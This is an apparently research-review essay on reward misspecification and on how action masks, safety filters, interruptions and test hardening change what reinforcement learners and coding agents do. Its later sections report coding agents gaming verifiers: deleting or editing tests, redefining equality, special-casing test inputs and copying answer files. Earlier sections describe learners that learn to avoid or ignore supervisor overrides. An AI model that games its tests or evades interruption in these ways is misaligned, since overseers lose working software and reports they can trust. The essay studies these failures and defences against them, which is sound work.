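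Shrinking the permitted set can remove clashes but never add one, because any two policies in the smaller set were also in the larger one. The outcome can still get worse, since it depends on which policy the learner chooses, and the number of clashes doesn't determine that. The cleaning robot with the bin had four policies, and its written reward put four of the six pairs in the wrong order. Banning only the bin trick left two wrong pairs out of three, but the true value of the chosen policy fell from 7 to 0.

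### Why randomising brings the clashes back

The two-room reward is safe only if the robot cleans the same set of rooms every day. Suppose it may also choose rooms at random each day, and it cleans the whole house on 60% of days and nothing on the others. The table compares this with cleaning the attic and kitchen every day.

| Policy | Written reward per day | True value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Attic and kitchen every day | 1 | 2 |
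| Whole house on 60% of days | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The written reward now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no useful safe simplification exists when a learner may use any policy, including ones that make a random choice at the start and stick to it. They mix the best policy with the worst one. Suppose a third policy matches a 50% mixture on one reward and a 67% mixture on the other, as the attic and kitchen do here. The two rewards then disagree about whether the third policy is better than any mixture between those percentages. To avoid every such disagreement, the two rewards must rank all policies identically, or one of them must give every policy the same return.

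Many learners can't commit to a random choice in this way, because they choose afresh at every step. A different proof covers them, and it relies on a property of the return:

> return = sum, over all states and actions, of reward × visit count

The visit count is the average number of times a policy takes an action in a state, with later visits discounted. If a policy twice takes an action with a reward of 3 and takes another with a reward of −1 four times, its return without discounting is 6 − 4 = 2. Doubling a visit count doubles its contribution to the return, so the return is linear in the visit counts.

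Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. For a given reward, the points that score the same as a chosen policy lie on a flat surface, and better policies lie on one side of it. A second reward has its own surface through the same point. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and the region between them contains points that are better on one reward and worse on the other.

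The permitted set *contains an open set* if it includes some policy together with every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Unless the two rewards' surfaces coincide and the same side is better for both, some of those neighbours are better under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the rewards hackable. If the surfaces do coincide in this way, the rewards rank all policies alike, not only the neighbours, because returns are linear.

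This result holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. It still applies if a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set.

But the standard is very strict. Suppose an owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the written reward mistakenly gives the kitchen 1.9. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 78% of days scores 1.95 on both rewards. That beats cleaning the kitchen every day on the written reward (1.9) but not on the true one (2). The two rewards are therefore a hackable pair, even though choosing the worse of these policies lowers the true reward by only 0.05. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

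### What happens after a ban

Skalse and colleagues do not spell this out, but their theorem still applies after a designer bans some actions, provided the learner may randomise among the rest. Removing actions leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, with its own states, actions and visit counts, and the learner's new permitted set contains an open set within that problem. A flawed reward is therefore safe only if it ranks all the remaining policies correctly or is indifferent among them.

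Banning some actions can make a flawed reward safe to maximise, but only if the ban covers the right ones. For example, the cleaning robot's reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, which the owner also values. If the owner locks the kitchen, the reward matches the owner's values for everything the robot can still do, and randomising does no harm. If the owner locks the attic instead, the reward still omits the kitchen, so cleaning the bedroom on half of all days earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen every day, even though the first is worth 0.5 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

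Even with the well-placed lock, the owner can get at most 2, because the kitchen never gets cleaned. Without the lock, a robot that fully maximised the same reward would also have delivered at least 2. The lock prevents clashes along the way, which matters if training stops early, but it doesn't improve the final result.

### What a finite set guarantees

Restricting the learner to a finite set of policies helps, for example by requiring one fixed action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, there is then a different reward that is safe and still distinguishes between some policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward until every preference is reversed. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that ranks some policies as equal but puts no pair in the wrong order.

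If the three rooms have values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and the designer gradually lowers the kitchen's reward, the ranking of the eight possible combinations stays the same until the kitchen's reward reaches 1.5 and ties with the bedroom's. The reward is safe at 1.5, but at 1.4 it wrongly ranks the bedroom above the kitchen.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem omits a condition, which is that the visit counts of the permitted policies must not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can clean on none, half or all of its days, and has no other choice to make. Any reward ranks more cleaning higher, ranks it lower, or ranks all three policies equally, so no reward can tie two of the policies without tying all three. The only alternatives to the true ranking are its exact reverse and a tie among all three. A set of two policies always fails the condition, because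 two points always lie on a line. The paper describes the omission as minor because the condition is easy to meet in practice.

Designers also have less freedom to simplify a reward than the theorem might suggest. A problem with two states and two actions has four fixed policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found that rewards could produce only 12 of those rankings. Any reward that tied three of the policies also tied the fourth.

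The main limitation for a designer with a flawed reward is that the theorem guarantees only that some safe reward exists. This is an inference from the theorem, not a point Skalse and colleagues make, but their example supports it. A robot limited to fixed sets of rooms has only eight policies, yet the reward for the attic alone is still hackable. The proof doesn't help the designer find a better reward, because it starts from the true reward, which the designer has failed to write down.

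A finite set of permitted policies does tolerate small errors in the reward. In the example with values of 1, 1.5 and 2, any kitchen reward between 1.5 and 2.5 ranks the eight combinations correctly. If the robot can randomise, only a reward of exactly 2 does. The more the permitted policies differ in true value, the larger the errors a designer can make without changing their order. This protects against rewards that are slightly wrong, but an exploit usually arises because the reward is badly wrong about some behaviour.

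### When the learner is wrong about the world

A learner can also go wrong with a perfect reward if it plans with an inaccurate model of how the world responds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to this case, calling two models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. The paper proves that if the permitted set contains an open set, any two models are exploitable unless both rank the policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy equally good.

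For finite sets, however, it finds no counterpart to the guarantee about rewards. Its counterexample has two states, each with one correct action that earns 1. The learner has three policies: always correct, always wrong, and correct in only one of the states. Under any model of how the world moves between the states, the first policy earns 1 at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore ranks them the same way, so there is no *different* model that is also safe.

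This counterexample shows that a proof about flawed rewards does not carry over to flawed models. Because every wrong model in it is harmless, it does not show that restricting a learner to a few policies leads the learner to exploit errors in its model.

The paper does offer another kind of guarantee, which limits how far ahead the learner plans. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for what happens next, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The models cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, provided that

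> 1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. With δ = 0.0025 and ε = 1, the limit is 20 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, which is within the limit, but 0.99 gives 100, which would require the model's error to fall below 0.0001. This guarantee holds for every permitted set, so a designer who trains a learner in an imperfect simulator may gain more from shortening the learner's horizon than from removing actions.

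### Why the shape of the set matters

Theorems about hackability show that the written and true rewards can clash, but not whether training will run into a clash. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how it can. The visit counts that a learner can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the written reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

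In an invented example, a robot has 10 hours to divide between cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen. An hour in the attic is worth 1 to the owner and an hour in the kitchen is worth 2, but the written reward swaps these values. The robot starts with a plan of no cleaning and adds two attic hours for each kitchen hour, which is the fastest way to raise its reward. Once it has allocated all 10 hours, it begins replacing kitchen hours with attic hours.

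| Restriction | True value when training first meets a limit | True value at the end | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 10 | 20 |
| At most 5 hours in the attic | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Only 5 hours in total | 6.7 | 5 | 10 |

The limit on attic hours changes the shape of the set. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can earn more reward only by cleaning the kitchen, so the true value keeps rising. The limit excludes nothing the owner would want, since the best plan is to spend all 10 hours in the kitchen. Halving the total time removes more policies but leaves a set of the same shape, so the true value rises and falls as before.

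How often the true value falls this way depends on the problem. Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of rewards in many small artificial environments, and the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The fall was less likely when the two rewards pointed in similar directions.

### An experiment with finer and coarser controls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on what happens as a learner gains more options. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained learners with neural networks of different sizes, since a larger network can represent more policies.

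For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the true objective included short journeys, but the written reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the motorway keep up their speed. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped cars never arrived.

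The other four rewards caused no such fall. In *Riverraid*, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible was a good stand-in for the game score, because larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so the five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail.

Pan and colleagues' test of action resolution comes closest to isolating the effect of a smaller permitted set. In the traffic simulation, the learner chooses the acceleration of each of its cars. They rounded that choice to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so with ε = 0.5, an acceleration of 1.3 becomes 1.5. A larger ε makes the learner's control coarser without changing the reward or the size of the network.

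As control became finer, the written reward stayed about constant and the true reward fell. So coarse control left the road users better off while barely lowering the written reward. Unlike the bans on the cleaning robot, it did not require anyone to identify an exploit first.

If finer control had helped the learner find a better exploit, the written reward should have risen. Several ways of driving may instead have earned nearly the same reward, with finer control changing which one the learner settled on. The finite-set theorem doesn't explain why rounding helped, because a learner can still randomise among the rounded accelerations.

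Pan and colleagues ran this test in only one environment and with one size of network, and no later study appears to have repeated it directly. In a related test on the pandemic task, Pan and colleagues varied what the learner could observe. When more of the simulated population was tested for infection, the true reward tended to fall, with no clear effect on the written one. This agrees with the first test's result, but the drop was small.

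The closest later case is a screen-navigating agent described in *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025). The agent could click or declare a task complete, and its reward depended mainly on its last turn. Early in training, its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose sharply, because it had found a shortcut through the "complete" action instead of learning which buttons to click. The researchers reduced the variety of actions to stop this. Unlike Pan and colleagues, they had already seen the exploit and knew which action it relied on, so the case supports a targeted restriction rather than a general one.

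In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the environments from the 2022 experiment to test a way of repairing a flawed reward. They train a policy on the flawed reward, collect preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the original had overrated. This method matched or beat others that learned a reward from scratch or corrected the flawed one differently. The result suggests that some of these rewards need changes in only a few situations, which makes repair a serious alternative to restricting the learner. But repair requires someone who can recognise the better run, and the preferences in these experiments were simulated.

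More capable learners don't always do worse on the true objective. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. *SpecBench* compares different models, not versions of one learner trained on a flawed reward, so it doesn't contradict the traffic results. A more capable learner can carry out more exploits, but it can also write better software, and a restriction that limits its abilities in general may take away both.

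## Whether the learner adapts to the restriction itself

A restriction can change a learner's behavior well before the restriction takes effect. When a shield or a human operator intervenes, this changes what happens next, and the learner may treat the intervention as part of the environment, like a wall. It can then learn to seek or avoid the intervention, even though the reward is unchanged.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Based on these rewards alone, the robot averages 0.5 for going outside and 0.6 for sorting, so it has a reason to stay indoors.

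Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, a property they call safe interruptibility. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, needs only a small change to its training rule to have it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the same question for several learners at once.

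### Three kinds of training objective

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this result to almost any kind of interference. Their model adds one element to the usual states, actions and rewards:

> P(a | π, s) = the probability that the learner carries out action a in state s, given its policy π

This is normally the probability that the policy chooses a, but a mask can change it, as can an operator who sometimes takes over or a damaged motor that responds unreliably.

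Langlois and Everitt compare three training objectives that are equivalent when the learner always carries out the action it chooses, but can differ when it doesn't. The simplest is total reward. Algorithms that use this objective, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies with the restriction in place and keep those that earn the most.

Q-learning uses an objective called Bellman optimality, which gives each action in each state a value:

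> value of an action = reward + γ × highest value of any action in the next state

This formula assumes that the learner will be free to take the best action in the next state. The values, and the policy based on them, are therefore the same as they would be without the restriction.

Sarsa uses the value of one next action instead of the highest value. In what Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa, this is the action the learner carried out, so the values reflect the restriction. In virtual Sarsa, the algorithm draws the next action from its own policy, regardless of what the learner did, and the values match those of Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proposed this change.

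A learner can adapt to a restriction by heading for states where the restriction rarely applies, or by making choices within a state that don't trigger it. Training on total reward can produce both responses, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produce neither. Empirical Sarsa produces only the first, because its value estimates account for later interference but not for the chance that the current choice will be overridden.

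Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. In one of the paper's examples, the restriction replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. That action looks best until the policy always chooses it, but then the restriction replaces it, which makes choosing it a bad choice.

### A road with a speed limiter

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take either of two roads. Road A gives a reward of 10 at full speed and 4 at low speed, but a limiter forces the vehicle to low speed 90% of the times it tries to go at full speed. The average reward for trying is therefore 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Road B gives a reward of 6 and has no limiter.

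Q-learning values road A at 10 because full speed is the best action there, so it takes A but earns only 4.6. Empirical Sarsa values A at 4.6, so it takes B. An evolution strategy also takes B, because policies that take B earn more.

Now add a medium speed on road A that pays 7 and never triggers the limiter.

| Algorithm | Value of road A | Road taken | Speed chosen on A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
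| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | 10 | A | Full | 4.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 4.6 | B | Full, if it were there | 6 |
| Evolution strategy | 7 | A | Medium | 7 |

Empirical Sarsa misses the medium speed because, once on road A, it would compare 10 for full speed with 7 for medium and choose full speed.

The better algorithm depends on how long the limiter will stay. If it is permanent, Q-learning passes up better options. If engineers use it only during testing, Q-learning has already learned the right road and earns 10 once they remove the limiter, while empirical Sarsa keeps taking road B, which earns 6, until further training corrects it.

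### Drinking the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a collection of small test problems. In one, an agent walks to a goal past a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version, on a four-by-two grid. After the agent drank, a random move replaced its chosen one 90% of the time, and most of the random moves led away from the goal.

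Q-learning and virtual Sarsa calculated the value of drinking the whisky as if they would stay in control of every later move, and they learned to drink it. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. In two further experiments, where a supervisor could override the agent, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the overrides, while the other two responded to them.

Whether a learner adapts to the restriction depends on which next action its training rule uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or another one (off-policy). But Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

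The same blindness is useful when a designer wants a learner to disregard interruptions, but harmful when the learner should protect its own ability to act. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose whether a learner has it. If the training data record the action the agent chose rather than the one it carried out, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

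These results don't show what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and are common in robotics. Langlois and Everitt tried a basic one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The more a policy favoured an option, the less often the agent got it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the option with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the option with reward −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the options with rewards 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation for REINFORCE's different behaviour to future work.

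### When the restriction never lifts

The proof that Q-learning ignores a restriction requires the learner to carry out every action in every state infinitely often during training. The speed limiter meets this requirement, because 10% of the attempts at full speed succeed, but a permanent mask does not. To meet it, Orseau and Armstrong cap the chance that an interruption takes effect and let the cap rise slowly towards 1. With one cap that their proof allows, 1 − 1/log t after t steps, the cap is still only about 93% after a million steps.

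If the limiter worked every time, the vehicle would never reach full speed on road A, and Q-learning's estimate for full speed would stay at its starting value. If that value were 0, Q-learning's estimate for road A would be 4 (leaving out the medium speed), and the vehicle would take road B. If it were 20, the vehicle would take road A forever, because no experience could correct the estimate.

Designers can avoid this by building the mask into the training rule, so that the formula takes the highest value among permitted actions only. Road A is then worth 4, and the vehicle takes road B. This learner finds the best policy within the masked problem, so it too takes the mask into account when choosing its route. The masked policy-gradient learners in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game also adapt to the mask, because their updates follow the return of the masked policy.

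A learner can end up with less reward when the mask is missing from its training rule, as Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. In their example, the path with the highest reward, 3, passes through an unsafe state. If the mask applies only when a trained learner picks its actions, the learner heads for the 3, is blocked at the unsafe step and ends up with 1. If the mask is also in the training rule, the learner takes a different route from the start and gets 2, the highest reward on any safe route. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar result for a shield that replaces unsafe actions. When the replacement is built into the training rule, the values converge to the best possible under the restriction.

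Kalweit and colleagues also compared the mask with an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. With the mask, the learner needed 25% less experience to find the best safe route when there was one misleading path, and up to 90% less when there were ten.

A masked learner's foresight also matters when the reward is flawed. The learner can pursue, from the start, the best exploit that the mask still allows, without first being blocked.

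### Learners that come to depend on a filter

A safety filter is a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Like the strategy-game agents that lost their masks, a learner trained with a filter may do badly if the filter later fails or engineers remove it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some agents trained with a filter, some with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often each group succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

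| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter, probably because the filter had kept it from crashing during training and so it had no crashes to learn from. Nearly all the improvement in unfiltered success came from the penalty, since the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is too small to mean much in 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent collisions during training and speed up learning.

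*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes action aliasing, a mechanism that helps explain this dependence. Suppose a filter limits a car to 50 km/h. Requests for 60 and 200 both become 50 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the learner to prefer 60. If someone removes the filter, the car may accelerate to 200.

Aliasing can also stop learning altogether. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing stalled 4 of 10 training runs because the learner's value estimates became the same for a range of actions. Penalizing the filter's corrections fixed this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends basing the value estimates on the actions the filter lets through, so that they don't credit actions that never happened. Kushwaha and Biron tried this too, and some runs still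 stalled.

### How large the penalty has to be

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the size of the penalty, which was a weight multiplied by the square of the filter's correction. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt, and the maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter on | Score without it |
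|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, the drone flew well with the filter and hardly at all without it. At a weight of 10, its average score no longer depended on the filter. But without the filter, drones still broke the limits at every weight, although less often at higher ones. The score measures only how closely the drone follows its path, so a drone that scores well without the filter may still be unsafe.

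In principle, this penalty need not change the best behaviour while the filter is on. Instead of an unsafe action, the learner can propose the filter's replacement, which produces the same movement without the penalty. In this respect, penalties for corrections are safer than most of the bonuses and penalties that designers add to a reward. The learner may have scored lower at a weight of 100 because its actions were partly random during training, so it had to keep further from the limits to avoid accidental corrections.

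Recent robotics work uses the same remedy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance between the proposed and filtered actions from the reward. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with a filter and a reward for needing fewer corrections, then removes both before deployment. The paper acknowledges that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee.

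### Keeping the filter in place

The alternative is to accept the dependence and never remove the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the best policy with the filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter operates in training and in use and changes an action only when that action could make a later failure unavoidable. A more cautious filter can exclude better policies, so Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive one available.

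Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied this approach to a game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that kept their filter throughout won more often in simulation than robots trained with any of eight other safety methods, including penalties and caps on average cost. The robots with filters needed no extra reward for cooperating with them.

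Like other shields, a filter can hurt performance if it is added only after training. The drone that had trained without a filter lost about 10% of its score when one was added. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and a policy together, also found that performance fell when the policy did not train through the filter. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model of the environment to simulate retraining with a shield, because actual retraining might take many attempts.

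A permanent filter depends on the accuracy of its model of the world, and training can take the learner outside the conditions in which that model is accurate. Kushwaha and Biron's filter included a safety margin meant to cover the model's errors on 95% of steps, but on the policies that training produced, it covered them on as few as 3%. The model's data came from a policy whose actions varied very little, and for one drone the model had the wrong sign for a motor's effect on vertical speed. Collecting data with more varied actions restored coverage to 88–96% on the drone tasks, whereas recalculating the margin for the old model made it 5 to 13 times larger.

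## Removing an exploit compared with penalising it in coding agents

The filters on robots and drones mostly blocked accidents. Coding agents allow a closer comparison of the two approaches, because they can often use exploits that a developer could either remove or penalise. A coding agent is a language model that reads a task description, edits a program's files and runs commands. When it finishes, a script called a verifier runs tests on the result. During training, attempts that pass earn a reward.

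The written reward for a coding agent is for passing the tests, but the true objective is software that does what the description asks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. An agent can also pass without a correct solution, for instance by deleting the failing tests.

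A policy that deletes the tests is in the permitted set only if the agent can edit the folder that holds them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also makes exploits depend on access. It adds known exploits to ordinary tasks by giving the agent extra files and actions, without changing the reward function.

Exploitable verifiers are common. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%.

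### Hiding the tests or locking them

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. If the description implies that a function should return 4, a changed test might pass only if it returns 5. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. On 349 tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other.

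The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Others redefined what counts as equal, so that a wrong answer matched the expected one. Some wrote programs that kept track of earlier calls and gave different answers to the same input, and others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. This was a loss from exclusion, because agents could no longer use the tests to check their work. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them and restored performance on the original tasks, so it ruled out little of value, but the other three ways of cheating still worked.

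How much the lock helped depended on how a model usually cheated. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats on the contradictory tests, so they had more ways left to cheat. These models did not train under the new restrictions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to use the remaining methods more.

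Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This measure expanded the set of permitted actions, so agents could honestly stop working on an impossible task. Previously, they had to keep submitting solutions and reading reports of failed tests.

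### Hardening tasks that agents can solve honestly

Most real tasks do have an honest solution, and an agent whose exploit is closed could either find that solution or fail. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on such tasks, including cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the baseline version, as in many public benchmarks, the agent could reach grading scripts and leftover data. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

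Thaman then tried four protective measures, separately and together.

| Measure | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | Changes file names, or adds a code that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent did each step, for example by recomputing results | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Removes folders that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
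| Protected grading | Runs the grader out of reach, locks its files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | – | 0.8% |

Reduced file access is the only measure that purely restricts actions. Step verification corrects the reward, because a forged result no longer earns a pass, and randomised outputs work similarly. Protected grading both restricts actions and corrects the reward. If each measure had removed its usual share of what the others left, all four together would have left about 1.3%. They actually left 0.8%, which suggests that they covered different exploits.

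The success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Success means a correct answer, however the agent got it. In one task, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log. It found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. After the file was removed, o3 solved the task honestly.

Hardening may have a greater downside when the agent can't solve the task honestly. Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding exploits, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On harder tasks, closing an exploit may leave the agent with no solution at all.

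Zeng and colleagues separated the effect of isolating the grader from that of later repairs. They first moved the grader into its own sandbox and copied across only the files or folders that a correct solution would change. A pair of AI models then took turns finding exploits and repairing them. To test the result, they told Claude Opus 5 to cheat on 102 tasks, giving it either hints from published exploits or access to the verifier's code.

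| Version of the tasks | Cheating succeeds, with hints | Cheating succeeds, with code in view | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader moved | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After further repairs | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the published exploits but few of the attacks by a model that could read the verifier. The sandbox still had to accept the agent's files. In one task, those files included the tests, so the agent could replace the genuine tests with altered ones. A repair prevented this by copying only a single program file.

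Collecting exploits first and repairing them all at once worked less well. With the code in view, 72.5% of attacks still succeeded, and honest success fell to 83.0%. When Zeng and colleagues accepted only repairs that kept known honest solutions working, honest success recovered to 93.8%, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose to 83.3%.

### Three responses to the same detector

None of these experiments included a penalty. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, because several training runs used the same detector and differed only in what happened after it flagged an attempt.

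The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 256 coding projects with eight kinds of loophole. The model had first been trained on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of cheating, so it could already use some exploits. Each of the 160 training steps used 16 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The detector flagged attempts that changed the tests, read stored answers or interfered with the comparison of results. It also reran each solution in a clean copy of the project, without the stored answers, to see whether it still worked.

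The researchers compared three responses to a flagged attempt:

- a penalty, which set its reward to zero;
- masking, which left it out of the training update;
- repair, which let it keep its reward but had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, patch the project so that the exploit would fail in future.

One version of repair also copied successful patches to similar projects. The final test allowed eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the model solved correctly at least once in eight attempts.

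| Response | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | Average success per attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| Penalty | 0.14% | 0% | 16.0% | 38.3% |
| Masking | 0.23% | 0.1% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Repair, one project at a time | 0.30% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
| Repair, with copying | 0.06% | 0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |

The penalty suppressed cheating almost as well as repair with copying, and slightly better than repair one project at a time. The larger difference was in the number of tasks solved out of 120: 56 for repair with copying, 48 for masking, 46 for the penalty and 26 for no treatment.

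Lu and colleagues' statistical tests favour repair over both alternatives, but they account only for chance in the choice of tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different gap. When patches took effect 50 steps late, Pass@8 was 39.2%, close to the penalty's score, although cheating during training was still only 0.38%. The delay may have held back learning, or the lower score may be due to chance.

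Lu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the model's written reasoning, and it failed to reduce cheating.

### Why the penalty led to fewer solved tasks

The training method compares attempts at the same task with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage:

> advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

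Suppose 16 attempts at a hard task consist of four cheats, one honest solution and 11 failures, and a pass earns 1.

| Response | Reward for cheats | Reward for honest solution | Reward for failures | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cheating and honest work, with four times as many cheats |
| Penalty, only cheats flagged | 0 | 1 | 0 | Honest work |
| Penalty, honest solution flagged too | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
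| Masking, honest solution flagged too | Left out | Left out | 0 | Nothing |
| Repair, after the patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | Honest work |

With a perfect detector, penalising an exploit gives the same rewards as successfully patching it, and does so sooner, because the patch comes only after the first cheat has been rewarded. The two methods therefore differ largely because of false alarms.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the detector's clean rerun stopped after eight seconds, while the full tests allowed 30. A correct but slow program could therefore pass the tests but lose its reward. The penalty cancelled rewards for more than ten times as many valid solutions as cheats. This is distortion in the sense used earlier, because the penalised reward ranked slow, correct programs no higher than wrong ones. A longer time limit might have closed part of the gap, but Lu and colleagues did not test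 one.

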